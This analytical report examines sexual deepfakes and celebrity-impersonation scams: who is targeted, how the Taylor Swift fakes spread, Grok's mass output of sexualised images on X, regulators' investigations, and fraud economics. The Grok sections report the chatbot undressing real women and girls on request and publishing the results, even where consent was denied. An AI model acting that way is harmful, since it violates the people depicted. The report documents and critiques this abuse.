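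MrDeepFakes had the same pattern. Each of its ten most frequent targets appeared in between 1% and 2% of all the videos, while over 40% of the people on the site appeared in only one video. A typical "celebrity target" is therefore a moderately known woman with one or two fakes. Her situation is more like a private target's than a global star's, though news coverage and policy debates usually start with the stars.

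### Has the abuse moved from celebrities to everyone?

In *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui and colleagues argue that targeting has shifted from celebrities toward private people. They put private people at 55.8% of targets, up from 4.7% in earlier research. That would be a twelvefold increase in a few years if the two figures measured the same thing.

They probably don't. The abstract doesn't name the earlier research, but Han and colleagues found that 95.3% of the MrDeepFakes targets they investigated were women, which leaves 4.7%. Someone seems to have taken that 4.7% to be private people, when it is the targets who were not women. The closest figure to a private share in Han's data is the 14% who fell below the fame threshold. Even that is a share of people, while the 55.8% is a share of images and videos.

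Correcting the baseline still leaves a large difference between 14% and 55.8%, but MrDeepFakes prohibited private targets, while the 4chan board lets people request anyone. MrDeepFakes moderators enforced their rule badly, but most users followed it, and those who wanted pictures of a neighbour had reason to go elsewhere. Comparing the two sites therefore can't show whether people have shifted from targeting celebrities to targeting private individuals.

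Older evidence from a venue with no celebrity rule supports the same conclusion. In 2020 Sensity, formerly Deeptrace, investigated a Telegram bot that made a fake nude from one photograph of a woman. According to Sensity's *Automating Image Abuse*, the seven channels connected to the bot had a combined 103,585 members, though some people belonged to several. The Miami Herald reported that 63% of the bot's users polled by Sensity mainly wanted to undress women they knew in real life.

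Sensity's other figure, 70%, is harder to interpret because two outlets define it differently. Science Times' *Telegram Bot Steals Pictures of Women and Creates "Deepfake" Versions* (2020) gives it as the share of targets who were private individuals, based on what users reported. BuzzFeed News' *Thousands Of Women Have No Idea* gives it as the share of photographs that came from social media or private sources, which would tell us less, because influencers' pictures come from social media too. Either way, Sensity found 99% entertainers in 2019 and mostly private women a year later, after looking in a different place. Rappler reported that Sensity drew attention to the contrast.

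| Venue | Whom users could target | What researchers measured | Private or little-known share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telegram bot, 2020 | Any woman | Users' stated interest | 63% |
| MrDeepFakes, 2023 | Celebrities only | People depicted | 14% |
| 4chan board, 2026 | Anyone | Images and videos | 55.8% |
| 4chan board, 2026 | Anyone | Requests | 74.8% |
| Grok on X, 2026 | Anyone, within X's restrictions | Target entries | 22.7%, with frequent errors |

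The share does not rise steadily from the top of the table to the bottom. It is high where the venue exists to serve requests about people the user knows, and low on a site built for an audience of strangers. Grok falls in between, perhaps because its answers are public and a picture of a famous person gets more reactions than one of a colleague.

A few active people can also shift the counts within a venue. Cui and colleagues identified 61 regular image makers on the 4chan board, who together posted about a fifth of all the items. Six of the ten most active opened threads with their own conditions. One refused celebrities and Instagram personalities and accepted only Asian women from the requester's own life. Another asked for each woman's name and her relationship to the requester. If one of these makers had preferred actresses that month, celebrities would have made up more of the board's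 count. The Grok data have the same weakness, since nine users accounted for a fifth of the confirmed cases.

It is still reasonable to think that more private people are affected than before, because the tools now need only one photograph and cost very little. The 4chan images provide limited evidence of this. SDXL, a generator for which people have made many models of specific celebrities, accounted for 36.4% of the newly generated celebrity images but only 18.2% of those showing private people. Makers apparently use ready-made models for celebrities and other methods for private people.

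Reports from schools also suggest growth. *It Takes a Forum* cites incidents at nearly 90 schools in 28 countries since 2023, with at least 600 identified victims. Hawkins and colleagues cite a survey in which 15% of American high school students had heard of a sexual deepfake of someone connected with their school. These numbers also lack an earlier baseline, and some of the apparent growth may reflect that journalists and teachers now know what to look for. But it is hard to believe that anything similar was happening in 2018, when face swaps were the main method.

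So the number of private targets has very likely grown, although nobody has measured by how much. None of the evidence indicates that abuse of celebrities has fallen. On the same 4chan board, people were still making thousands of images of actresses and singers while fulfilling requests for classmates and colleagues. The abuse is better described as spreading to private targets than as shifting away from celebrities. Showing that the proportions have changed would require tracking one venue for several years with the same definition of a celebrity. Cui and colleagues recommend long-term work of this kind, but their data cover six weeks.

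### Why private targets are easy to overlook

Cui and colleagues are on stronger ground when they explain why earlier research found so few private people. They give three reasons.

The first is that private targets are scattered. The press covers thousands of images of one actress, but not the same number spread across thousands of different women who each appear only a few times. Scattering also makes private people's share of the images smaller than their share of the targets. If the 13,446 4chan items depicting private people showed each woman twice on average, there would be about 6,700 private women to 2,700 celebrities, and private people would make up 71% of the targets but only 56% of the items. The average of two is only an illustration, because the researchers do not report how many private individuals there were.

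They also point out that images of private people do not spread far. Strangers recognise an actress and repost her picture, so it reaches the public sites where researchers collect data. An image of a private woman rarely left the thread where someone had asked for it. This is the most important of the three reasons for interpreting the older studies, because it affects which images get into a sample at all. Researchers also count one fake of a celebrity several times when it is reposted, which inflates her share.

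Finally, reporters cover celebrities, who often have lawyers and publicists, while cases involving other women attract little public attention. These women may also stay silent to protect their privacy. Cui and colleagues infer from this that many cases go unreported. This is plausible, but their data come from the people who make and request the images, so they have no direct evidence of how many victims came forward.

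Ajder and colleagues looked up names in a database of well-known people, and Han and colleagues searched for news stories and social media accounts. Both methods can identify only people who have left a public record. Face-recognition software has the same limit, so "private" in these studies often means only "not recognised".

Surveys avoid this problem by asking people directly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a survey of over 16,000 people in ten countries, in which 2.2% said someone had generated intimate images of them without their consent. That is around 350 people, very few of whom can have been famous. But surveys miss people who don't know that such images of them exist. Sensity examined the pictures on Telegram in 2020 and thought most of the women had probably never learned that anyone had used their photographs.

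## How the images spread: Taylor Swift in 2024, Grok from 2025

Fake sexual images of private women rarely spread beyond the thread where someone requested them, but a single post of such images of Taylor Swift drew more than 47 million views on X in January 2024. The difference comes mostly from what other people do with the images after they are made.

### How a picture travels

A sexual deepfake usually reaches the public in stages. Someone makes it and posts it for people who like such images, often on a message board or in a private chat. Members copy it to larger sites, where ranking software shows it to people who weren't looking for it and others find it through search. A moderator may eventually delete the post, but people who saved the picture post it again.

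Fame speeds up almost every stage of making and spreading a deepfake. The maker may not need a photograph, because image generators can often produce a celebrity's likeness from the name alone. The first viewers recognise the celebrity and share the picture. Social networks generally promote posts that quickly get many reactions, including angry replies from fans. Many people search for the celebrity's name every day, so some will come across the fake without looking for it.

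Removal is the only stage where fame can help the target, because reporters start calling the platform. People who aren't famous have to rely on report forms. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* cites an audit of X by Qiwei and colleagues (2024), who reported nonconsensual sexual content to the site and saw no removals in three weeks. When they reported content as a copyright violation instead, X removed it quickly.

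Fast removal matters more for a celebrity, though. If a post's views double every hour, deleting it after 16 hours instead of 17 halves its total views, and deleting it after 10 prevents more than 99% of them. Real posts stop growing that fast sooner, but most people who see a fast-spreading post still see it late, and by then other accounts have copies.

### Taylor Swift, January 2024

Graphika, a company that studies disinformation, traced the Swift images to a 4chan community, where people made them for a daily challenge. Members of a Telegram group were also discussing how to get around the filters in Designer, Microsoft's image generator, to make pornographic pictures of celebrities. Both groups may have contributed, since the same people can use both platforms and pictures move easily between them.

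By 25 January the images had spread widely on X. The Verge reported that the most prominent post stayed up for about 17 hours. It got about 47 million views, but X counts a view each time a post appears on someone's screen, so fewer people than that saw it, and many of them probably scrolled past. By comparison, the median video on MrDeepFakes had about 14,300 views.

Swift's fans responded before X did much. They got the hashtag #ProtectTaylorSwift trending and filled the hashtags attached to the fakes with clips of her concerts, so people looking for the images found the clips instead. This used the site's ranking system to make the fakes harder to find, but it took far more people than a teacher or a minor actress could have organised.

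X said it would suspend accounts that had helped spread the images, but other accounts kept reposting them, and they reached other platforms. On 27 January X blocked searches for Swift's name, then restored them two days later. The block made the fakes harder to find but did not delete any. It also hid ordinary posts about Swift, which suggests that X had no quick way to find copies of the images.

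Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, called the fakes "alarming and terrible", and the company changed Designer to prevent similar images. The change could affect only new images made with Designer, and nobody outside the groups knows how many of the Swift images were made with it.

Politicians responded just as quickly. The White House press secretary called the images alarming, and before the end of the month two Democratic and two Republican senators introduced a bill that would let victims sue over "digital forgeries". By then, people had been making sexual deepfakes of less famous women for six years. The bill covered victims in general, so Swift's case may have helped some of those women. However, Congress did not pass a federal law on publishing such images until 2025.

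### Grok in 2025

People made the Swift images with a commercial tool and shared them in a closed or little-known group before they reached X. Grok, which is built into X, made most of these steps unnecessary.

In May 2025, 404 Media reported that X users were replying to women's photographs and asking Grok to "remove her clothes." Grok usually posted a public reply with an edited image of the woman in a bikini or lingerie. In August, The Verge found that Grok Imagine, xAI's tool for making images and videos, produced explicit footage of Swift without being asked for explicit content. xAI therefore had public warnings about both problems months before the abuse became widespread.

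On 29 December, X gave users a feature for altering real photographs, according to The Independent. Two days later Elon Musk, who owns X and xAI, posted a picture that Grok had made of him in a bikini. In a New York Times investigation, *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) link the surge in interest to that post. Grok published 311,762 images in the nine days before it and more than 4.4 million in the next nine, about 14 times as many. Users could reasonably have taken Musk's picture as permission, but the new feature and the post came too close together to separate their effects cleanly.

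Users asked Grok to put women in bikinis, transparent clothes or sexual poses. Some requests seem to have been more about humiliation than desire. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* describes images of a Holocaust survivor in a swastika bikini and of the corpse of Renée Good, whom an immigration agent had killed in Minneapolis on 7 January, in a bikini. Good was not a celebrity, but news coverage had made her face familiar enough for strangers to start editing pictures of her.

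Most of the people in the pictures were probably not famous. In *Grok Unleashed*, a report for the Paris-based nonprofit AI Forensics, Bouchaud (2026) collected 20,000 images that Grok made between 25 December and 1 January. An AI model recognised a public figure in only 6% of them. The 6% covers every kind of image, and many of the pictures of public figures may not have been sexual, since the most frequent subjects were Donald Trump, Musk and four footballers, all men. The model could also easily have missed people less famous than Lionel Messi, such as Indian television actresses. Conger and colleagues found that the women whose pictures users had altered included popular influencers, musicians and actresses as well as apparently ordinary users.

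### Making and publishing in one step

Grok combined the four steps that *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* lists: finding a tool, getting a photograph of the target, making the picture in private and posting it. Grok was already on X, and the photograph usually was too. A user typed a request under the photograph, and Grok replied publicly with the finished picture.

Users usually made the request under another person's post. In a sample of 50,000 posts mentioning Grok, Bouchaud found that 95.3% were replies, and 97.5% of those were replies to someone else. Only about a quarter of the posts clearly asked for an image, so these figures also include other requests, such as asking Grok to check a fact. The person who posted a photograph was also not always the person in it. But the report describes teenagers who posted pictures of themselves with a harmless request, after which other users replied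 asking for sexual versions and Grok complied.

Posting the fakes as replies on X changed who saw them. Most of the women whose photographs went through the Telegram bot in 2020 probably never learned of it. X normally notifies people of replies, so a woman who had posted a selfie could discover the fake within minutes, under a post her friends and followers were already reading. Her audience was much smaller than that of a celebrity fake, which spreads because strangers know the face, but it was mostly people who knew her or had chosen to follow her.

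Merging the steps also removed several points where somebody might have stopped. A person who makes a picture at home still has to decide to publish it, and a website has to accept the upload. Grok users could not look at the image before deciding whether to publish it. The user's post contained only words, and the image appeared under the chatbot's account, so a moderator looking for people who upload abusive pictures would have found no picture in the request. The request was also visible in the thread, so everyone who read it saw how to make another image.

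The same arrangement gave xAI unusual control. Because it ran the generator, it could refuse requests from all users at once, whereas nobody can recall a face-swapping program from thousands of home computers.

### How many images there were

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) produced the best-known estimate, about three million sexualised images in 11 days. It randomly sampled 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok had posted on X since 29 December. Of these, 12,995 (65%) were sexualised, according to a table in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Applying that share to the total gives 3,002,712.

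If the sample was random, it is large enough to keep the sampling error to about 30,000 images either way. The estimate of 23,000 images of children is less precise because it is based on only 101 images in the sample. Sampling error alone could put the true number anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000.

The definition of "sexualised" matters far more. According to Conger and colleagues, CCDH counted a picture if it showed someone in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. CCDH therefore classified pictures by how they looked, regardless of consent. If a woman asked Grok to change the background of a photograph of herself in swimwear, the result would count, as would the picture of Musk in a bikini. So the three million pictures can't all be assumed to be sexual deepfakes, although a large share of them probably are.

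It is also not entirely clear how CCDH sorted the pictures. CCDH describes the analysis as AI-assisted in its table, but a spokesperson quoted in South West Londoner's *Concerns rise over online harm after data reveals scale of sexualised images* called the sample "manually reviewed". Perhaps people checked what the software had flagged.

Conger and colleagues worked separately, so their estimate is a useful check. They used one AI model to find women in 525,000 images from the first week of January and another to identify sexual content, and reviewed a selection by hand. They concluded that at least 41% of Grok's images were sexualised pictures of women, or 1.8 million over nine days. The Independent reports CCDH's figure for women as almost two million over 11 days, so the two counts nearly agree when both cover only women. Bouchaud's sample is also broadly consistent, with 53% of the images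 showing people in minimal clothing.

Two other counts were based on Grok's public output. Copyleaks, a company that sells AI detection software, made what it called a conservative estimate for 31 December. The researcher Genevieve Oh monitored Grok for 24 hours on 5 and 6 January and counted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or undressed images an hour, 84 times as many as the five largest deepfake websites combined.

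| Count | Dates | What it included | Images per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyleaks | 31 December | Nonconsensual sexualised images in the stream it watched | 1 |
| Oh | 5–6 January | Sexually suggestive or undressed images | 112 |
| Conger and colleagues | 31 December – 8 January | Sexualised images of women | 139 |
| CCDH | 29 December – 8 January | Sexualised images of anyone | 190 |

The Copyleaks figure is much lower partly because the company tried to count only nonconsensual images and partly because it watched a limited stream on the day the surge began. The other three estimates differ by less than a factor of two. I would not rely much on the exact number of millions, but any of the three would make Grok a far larger producer of such pictures than the specialist sites. Those sites mostly host more explicit material, so comparing totals overstates the difference in harm.

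These counts cover only what Grok posted publicly on X. Its separate app and website let people make images and videos in private, so nobody outside the company can count them. Wired reported that the results there were much more graphic, including videos of female celebrities undressing.

### What xAI changed, and whom it blamed

X's first restriction, on 8 January (9 January in some reports), limited image creation by Grok's account to users who paid for premium features. Conger and colleagues report that this greatly reduced the number of images, but Futurism pointed out that paying users could still undress people in images. Non-paying users could still use X's "Edit image" button and Grok's own website and app.

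On 14 January X announced that Grok's account would no longer produce pictures of real people in revealing clothing, such as bikinis, for any user. Afterwards Grok mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still produced leotards and one-piece swimsuits, so users could still sexualise someone by choosing another garment. The new rule also did not apply to Grok's app or website. In March xAI limited image-making there to paying subscribers too, which probably reduced the volume of abuse but did not rule it out.

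Even so, Fontana and colleagues found cases on X throughout their sample from February and March, and Wired reported in June that Grok was still hosting sexualised deepfakes of famous women. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cites Reuters findings that Grok still made sexualised pictures even when users said the person had not consented.

X was also slow to remove the images. Of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample, 29% were still on X on 15 January, a week after the sample ended. Those are the most clearly illegal images, so X seems unlikely to have removed bikini pictures of adult women any faster.

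X argued that users were responsible. A spokesperson said anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would "suffer the same consequences as if they upload illegal content". xAI sent journalists an automatic reply that read "Legacy Media Lies". Musk said on 14 January that he knew of no naked images of minors made by Grok, but he did not address complaints about swimwear and sexual poses.

Users deserve some of the blame because they chose each woman and typed each request, so punishing only the company would be wrong. But X did more than host pictures that users had uploaded, since Grok generated the images and published them from its own account. And if X could sharply reduce their number in a day by restricting who could request them, the earlier volume depended on the company's choices as well as the users'.

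Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, mainly blames the company, arguing that it removed safeguards, or never built them, for the sake of speed, edginess and market value. She cites reporting, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. So few people probably could not have checked an image editor for a platform of X's size, though this does not prove the company's motive.

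### The investigations

Regulators in many countries opened cases within weeks, but eleven months later the two with the most direct power over X as a platform have not reached a decision.

Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation on 12 January into whether X broke its duties under the Online Safety Act, which include assessing the risk of illegal content and taking it down quickly once X knows about it (*Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, 2026). Ofcom can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and in the most serious cases can ask a court to have the site blocked. On 3 February it decided that it had no jurisdiction over xAI itself, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation. Ofcom's investigators then tested Grok on X from their own accounts.

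On 14 October Ofcom narrowed the case to illegal content. It had found that some accounts could reach pornography on X without proving their age. After X fixed this, Ofcom set aside the duties concerning children's access to harmful material. The News International described this as a new phase in which Ofcom would decide whether X had complied. Ofcom is more cautious. It says it is still gathering evidence and has yet to issue the provisional notice that must come before any finding against X. It promised another update before the end of the year.

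The European Commission opened its case on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. In *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), the Commission said it would examine whether X had assessed the risks of adding Grok. It also extended a 2023 investigation into how X manages the risks of its recommendation systems, the software that decides which posts people see.

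Vergnolle, writing on 3 December, treats the Commission's case as undecided. She found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentions Grok as a potential risk, and that one rates the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". X might argue that Grok is a separate product, but Vergnolle concludes that X should have included it because of its legal and technical links with the platform. This seems clearly right for the version of Grok that answers inside X's threads. She also questions whether Europe needs the ban on nudification tools that took effect in December 2026 if it does not enforce the rules it already had.

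Other authorities acted faster, though with different powers. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January, Malaysia on the 11th and the Philippines on the 16th. All three restored access within about three weeks, Malaysia and the Philippines after X or xAI had promised or introduced safeguards. The Indonesian and Malaysian blocks may have added to the pressure behind X's restriction of 14 January. But Ofcom had opened an investigation on the 12th and California's attorney general announced another on the 14th, so the restriction can't be credited to any one government.

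Canada's Privacy Commissioner concluded in June that Grok had violated the country's privacy law. French prosecutors searched X's Paris offices in February and summoned Musk to a hearing on 20 April. He did not attend, and prosecutors said the investigation would continue without him. Data protection authorities in Britain and Ireland also opened inquiries in February. By early March, the Irish police had 244 investigations into images made with Grok, about half involving suspected child sexual abuse material.

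## Scams that use a famous face or voice

Scammers use a famous person's likeness to start a conversation, whereas people who used Grok to undress women in photos mostly wanted the picture itself. Most of the fraud happens after that first contact, through phone calls, fake trading accounts and requests for more money. AI has made the first step cheaper and more convincing, but the rest of the fraud is much older, so it is hard to say how much of victims' losses deepfakes cause.

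### How a scam runs

A scammer first needs a public figure whom the intended victims trust. Martin Lewis, who founded the British consumer website MoneySavingExpert, believes criminals choose these figures methodically. *Warning* (Greeves, 2024) quotes him as almost certain that they record how well each celebrity attracts clicks and payments. He was guessing, but legitimate advertisers keep similar records, and scammers do change the face to suit the audience. *Beware these AI-generated scam ads falsely featuring Martin Lewis* (Sproson, 2026) describes a fake BBC story that shows Lewis to some British readers, Nigel Farage or Piers Morgan to others, and different people to readers in other countries.

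Scammers next collect footage, which is easy because television presenters and politicians have hours of clear speech online. Software can use these recordings to clone a voice, producing new sentences in it, and can redraw the speaker's lips to match. Sproson reports a jump in altered clips of Lewis, often with odd lip movements or slightly unnatural speech. Some scammers use still images instead of video. The fake BBC story uses AI-made stills of Lewis on a discussion programme, and a reverse image search suggested that their maker had started from a 2012 debate between Republican presidential candidates.

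The scammer then buys an advertisement or writes to people privately. An advertisement reaches many strangers in a day or two, while a private message reaches only one person but lets the scammer respond to whatever that person reveals. Some scammers advertise through other people's accounts. In *How crypto investment scammers peddle celebrity deepfakes online with ease*, an investigation for the consumer group Which?, Cavaglieri traced fake Lewis advertisements to a Facebook account that had last posted in 2021, which suggests that someone had taken it over.

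The first payment is usually small, often around £200. The FTC, the US consumer protection agency, says that in many investment scams the victim then sees false profits on a realistic trading site and may withdraw a little money, which builds enough trust for a larger payment. Later, the scammer refuses withdrawals until the victim pays more.

Scammers contact many victims again, sometimes offering to recover the lost money for a fee. ASIS International's *Half of 2025 U.S. Fraud Losses Were Linked to Cryptocurrency Scams* reports that the FBI received more than 10,500 complaints about these recovery scams in 2025, with estimated losses of $1.4 billion. That is about $133,000 per complaint, a figure so high that some people may have included their original losses. In July 2026, the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) warned that criminals were posing as its staff and using AI-generated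 videos to defraud previous victims.

### A fake endorsement: Ronaldo Nazário

In a fake endorsement, a celebrity appears to recommend a product. The product may be real, and people who believe the advertisement may lose little or no money.

In September 2024 a Facebook user posted a video in which Ronaldo Nazário, the retired Brazilian footballer, seemed to recommend Plinko, a game where players drop a ball down a board of pegs to win prizes. The video showed AI-made pictures of a teacher, a bus driver and a grocery worker with the average salary for each job, while an imitation of Ronaldo's voice claimed players could earn more. The download link led to a different game. According to the Oversight Board's *AI-Manipulated Video Promoting Gambling*, the sound did not match Ronaldo's lips, the post had more than 600,000 views, and over 50 users reported it.

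The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, took the case after one of those users reported the post and appealed. No human reviewer at Meta had seen the report or the appeal. Meta disabled a paid advertisement made from the post, but nobody then checked the post itself, so the video stayed on Facebook. Meta removed it only after the Board had picked out the case. The Board formally selected the case on 6 February 2025, according to Meta's *AI-Manipulated Video Promoting Gambling* (2025).

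Meta prohibited posing as a famous person to defraud people, but let only specialist teams enforce the rule. It told the Board that someone has to establish whether the celebrity really endorsed the product, and that ordinary reviewers in different regions might judge this differently. This is a real difficulty, since footballers do advertise games and betting. The Board replied that celebrities with genuine endorsements usually have other protection against mistaken removal, such as a contact at Meta. It overturned Meta's decision and recommended giving ordinary reviewers a list of signs to look for, including sound that doesn't match the lips.

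The Board was right about this video, which was obviously fake, but its list of signs will become less useful as fakes improve. Once the lips match the audio, a reviewer can't tell by looking whether Ronaldo agreed to the advertisement, and someone will have to ask his representatives.

### Investment fraud: Martin Lewis

In investment fraud, the famous person appears to endorse a scheme that doesn't exist, and a salesman takes over once the victim responds. The BBC's *'I was scammed out of £75k by Martin Lewis deepfake advert'* describes the case of Des Healey, a kitchen fitter from Brighton who wanted to earn a little extra money before Christmas.

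In August 2023 Healey saw a Facebook advertisement in which Lewis seemed to recommend a bitcoin scheme run by Elon Musk. Its makers had used AI to alter Lewis's real voice so that he appeared to be giving a television interview from home. Healey left his contact details, and someone called within ten minutes. A man who called himself Carl and claimed to be a financial adviser with over 20 years' experience helped him open an account and took £1,000. The money seemed to come back, though the screen Healey saw may have been fake. He then put in £5,000, all his savings, and was told he had to invest £10,000 to get it back. He took out four loans totalling £70,000. The fraud ended when his son listened to a call, heard rap music in the background and doubted that a bank would play it.

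Healey gave his phone number, and perhaps the first £1,000, because of the deepfake. Carl talked him into paying the other £75,000. Healey had seen Lewis say on television that he never endorses such things, and he still can't explain why this advertisement persuaded him, so public warnings from celebrities may help less than expected.

Scammers also use several celebrities to promote the same investment. Cavaglieri interviewed a former police officer from Belfast, whom she calls Karen. On Facebook, Karen saw fakes of Keir Starmer and Piers Morgan discussing investment bonds, and later the same day she saw a fake of Lewis promoting what appeared to be the same bonds. She took them for news stories that seemed to confirm each other, and she lost £2,350.

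### Romance fraud: Brad Pitt

Romance fraud begins with a private message and can go on for months before anyone asks for money. Anne, a 53-year-old French interior designer, first heard from someone claiming to be Brad Pitt's mother, who told her that Pitt "needed someone like me", according to Global News' *Brad Pitt scammer swindles woman out of $850K in romance scheme*. Someone posing as Pitt then wrote to her for more than a year. The Nightly's *Scammer using AI to pose as a sick Brad Pitt* reports that he sent poems and a picture of his supposed passport, proposed marriage, and promised expensive presents for which she had to pay €9,000 in customs fees.

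The false Pitt later made larger requests, saying he needed money for cancer treatment while his divorce from Angelina Jolie continued. Anne divorced her husband and sent the scammers the whole settlement. NZ Herald puts her total loss at €830,000. She began to doubt the story when she saw news of the real Pitt with his girlfriend, and then filed a fraud complaint. *Brad Pitt slams ‘awful’ AI scammers who faked relationship* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Pitt condemned the scammers and warned fans not to respond to unsolicited contact online.

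AI-made pictures of Pitt gave Anne a reason to believe the messages, but she talked to a French broadcaster about the writing: "There are so few men who write you this kind of thing." A scammer with a few edited photographs could have done much the same in 2015. AI may change this type of fraud more by drafting replies than by making pictures, because it lets one person keep many such correspondences going.

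Scammers often combine romance and investment fraud. In September 2024, Spanish police announced five arrests over another Brad Pitt impersonation scam, in which the gang met two women through an online fan page. Fortune (2024) reports that the gang convinced the women they were in a relationship with him, then proposed investments in projects that didn't exist, and took €325,000.

### What people lose, and how much of it involves AI

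The latest full-year official figures are for 2025. In Britain, UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) lists record losses of £221.5 million to investment scams and £39.2 million to romance scams. In the United States, the FTC recorded $1.1 billion in investment losses and $298 million in romance losses from scams that began on social media. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), which counts scams of any origin, recorded $8.6 billion in investment losses and $929 million in romance losses.

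| Source, 2025 | Investment | Romance | Separates AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Finance, bank customers | £221.5 million | £39.2 million | No |
| FTC, scams begun on social media | $1.1 billion | $298 million | No |
| IC3, all complaints | $8.6 billion | $929 million | Only if the complainant mentions it |

None of these figures counts celebrity scams separately. The figures from the two American sources can't simply be added, because the same person may complain to both. All of them miss people who never complain. The FTC cites research in which only 4.8% of mass-market fraud victims complained to a government agency or the Better Business Bureau. Totals differ even for one type of fraud in one country. Wrotham Parish Council's *Stay alert* (2026) gives British romance fraud losses of more than £102 million for 2025, over two and a half times the banks' figure, probably because its total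 also includes money that victims sent by other routes.

The FBI began to track AI as a separate category in its figures for 2025. PPC Land, a trade news site for advertisers, reports that 22,364 complaints mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million out of $20.9 billion. Investment fraud involving AI accounted for $632 million, about 7% of all investment fraud losses. Many victims may well not realise that AI was involved. The FBI says the gap between $632 million and the total demonstrates this, but the gap would look the same if most scammers had used no AI. The category also includes software that writes messages, so it isn't a count of deepfakes.

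According to Greeves, victims who contacted Action Fraud, then the British fraud reporting service, said they had lost £7 million to scams featuring Lewis in 2022 and £13 million in 2023. The BBC says the Lewis deepfake was first publicised in July 2023, so most or all of the 2022 losses probably came from older methods such as fake articles. Deepfakes could explain part of the rise in 2023, but scammers may also have bought more advertisements.

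UK Finance gives another reason for the growth, which has little to do with AI. British banks now check whether the name a customer types matches the account, which helps when a criminal poses as the customer's solicitor and supplies different bank details. Losses to several scams of that type fell to their lowest since 2020. The check does little against investment fraud, because the victim already trusts the recipient. Some frauds also take years to discover, so part of the 2025 loss dates from before the latest AI tools.

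### Why one victim in 100,000 is enough

The numbers in this example are invented.

| Step | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising | £10,000, at £10 per 1,000 views | 1,000,000 views |
| Viewers who click | 1% | 10,000 |
| Clickers who leave a phone number | 5% | 500 |
| Contacts who pay | 2% | 10 victims |
| Takings | £5,000 each on average | £50,000 |
| Callers and moving the money | £15,000 | |
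| Profit after all costs | | £25,000 |

The scam fails with 99.999% of viewers and still makes a profit of two and a half times its advertising budget. With the same costs, it would break even on five victims. Cheaper deepfakes hardly affect the profit directly, because making the video costs little compared with showing it. A more convincing video matters much more, because raising the share of viewers who click from 1% to 2% would double takings to £100,000 if nothing else changed.

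Real figures suggest that the example isn't exaggerated. Cavaglieri cites Fenimore Harper, a media research firm, which found that advertisers spent £21,000 in one month on more than 250 fake advertisements about Starmer, reaching up to 891,834 people. Victims of online investment scams who reported to Which? lost £11,865 on average, so two such losses would have covered the cost of the advertising. One man's loss of £162,000 makes up roughly a quarter of the total behind that average, and if he is excluded, it would have taken three.

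In November 2025 the Reuters reporter Jeff Horwitz bought advertisements promising a return of 10% a week, to see whether Meta would stop them. His account appears in *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*, the Pulitzer Prizes' reprint of a series on Meta. He planned to spend about $300. More than 20,000 people saw the advertisements and over three dozen sent inquiries, which works out to roughly $8 for each possible victim. He told everyone who inquired that he was a reporter. The advertisements did not feature a celebrity, and a trusted face would presumably have attracted more people.

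### What Meta earns from scam advertisements

According to internal Meta documents cited in the same series, the company projected in late 2024 that about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. That figure includes advertisements for illegal casinos and prohibited medical products, so it does not measure fraud alone. Meta estimated that it showed users 15 billion advertisements with clear signs of fraud a day and earned $7 billion a year from them. According to one document, Meta earned $3.5 billion every six months from advertisements with higher legal risk, such as those falsely claiming to represent a public figure or a brand. The document concluded that this income almost certainly exceeded the cost of any regulatory settlement over scam advertisements.

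Meta banned an advertiser only when its software was at least 95% certain of fraud. Below that level, a suspected scammer had to bid more to win the auction for advertising space. The higher price deters only scammers with thin profit margins. In the invented example, doubling the price of advertising would cut the profit from £25,000 to £15,000, and the price would have to reach three and a half times its original level to eliminate the profit. People who clicked on a scam were also likely to see more of them, because Meta's system chooses advertisements based on each user's interests.

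Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, called the 10% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" and said that many of the advertisements in it were legitimate, but he declined to give a corrected figure. He said user reports of scam advertisements had fallen by 58% in 18 months and that Meta had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam advertising in 2025. According to Stone, scam reports fell and revenue dropped slightly when Meta tested the higher bids. If so, the policy did some good beyond charging criminals more, but Meta still took money from advertisers it considered likely frauds.

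In 2022 Meta managers told staff to concentrate on scammers posing as celebrities and major brands, because such scams could upset public figures and advertisers. But in April 2025 employees found $250,000 of fraudulent cryptocurrency advertisements from an account claiming to belong to Canada's prime minister. According to one document, Meta's policies would not flag the account. Stone said Meta had removed the advertisements for other reasons.

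Checking every advertiser's identity would make it harder for a banned scammer to return under a new name. Meta estimated that this would cost about $2 billion and up to 4.8% of its revenue, and decided to do it only where the law required it. Taiwan made it a legal requirement, with a fine of $180,000 for each unverified scam advertisement. In Meta's tests in markets with such rules, verification immediately cut scam advertisements by as much as 29%. Taiwan's digital ministry reports a 94% fall in scam advertisements that impersonate someone, but over a longer period and with other measures, including the ministry's own scanning software. Meta's system showed the blocked advertisements more often in other countries, which offset some of the improvement.

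In Japan, Meta's staff identified the celebrity names people searched for in its public ad library, repeatedly searched for those names themselves, and deleted the fraudulent ads they found. According to the documents, the aim was to make scams "not findable" for regulators and journalists. Stone replied that the deleted ads also disappeared from Facebook and Instagram. That is a fair point about the celebrities whose names Meta searched for, but anyone people looked up less often would have benefited much less.

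### Face matching

Face matching compares the faces in a suspicious advertisement with reference pictures of people scammers might impersonate. It can connect hundreds of versions of an advertisement to the same person, even if the text and background differ. But a genuine endorsement also shows the person's face, so a match can't prove that an advertisement is fraudulent. Face matching also doesn't help when scammers use only a cloned voice.

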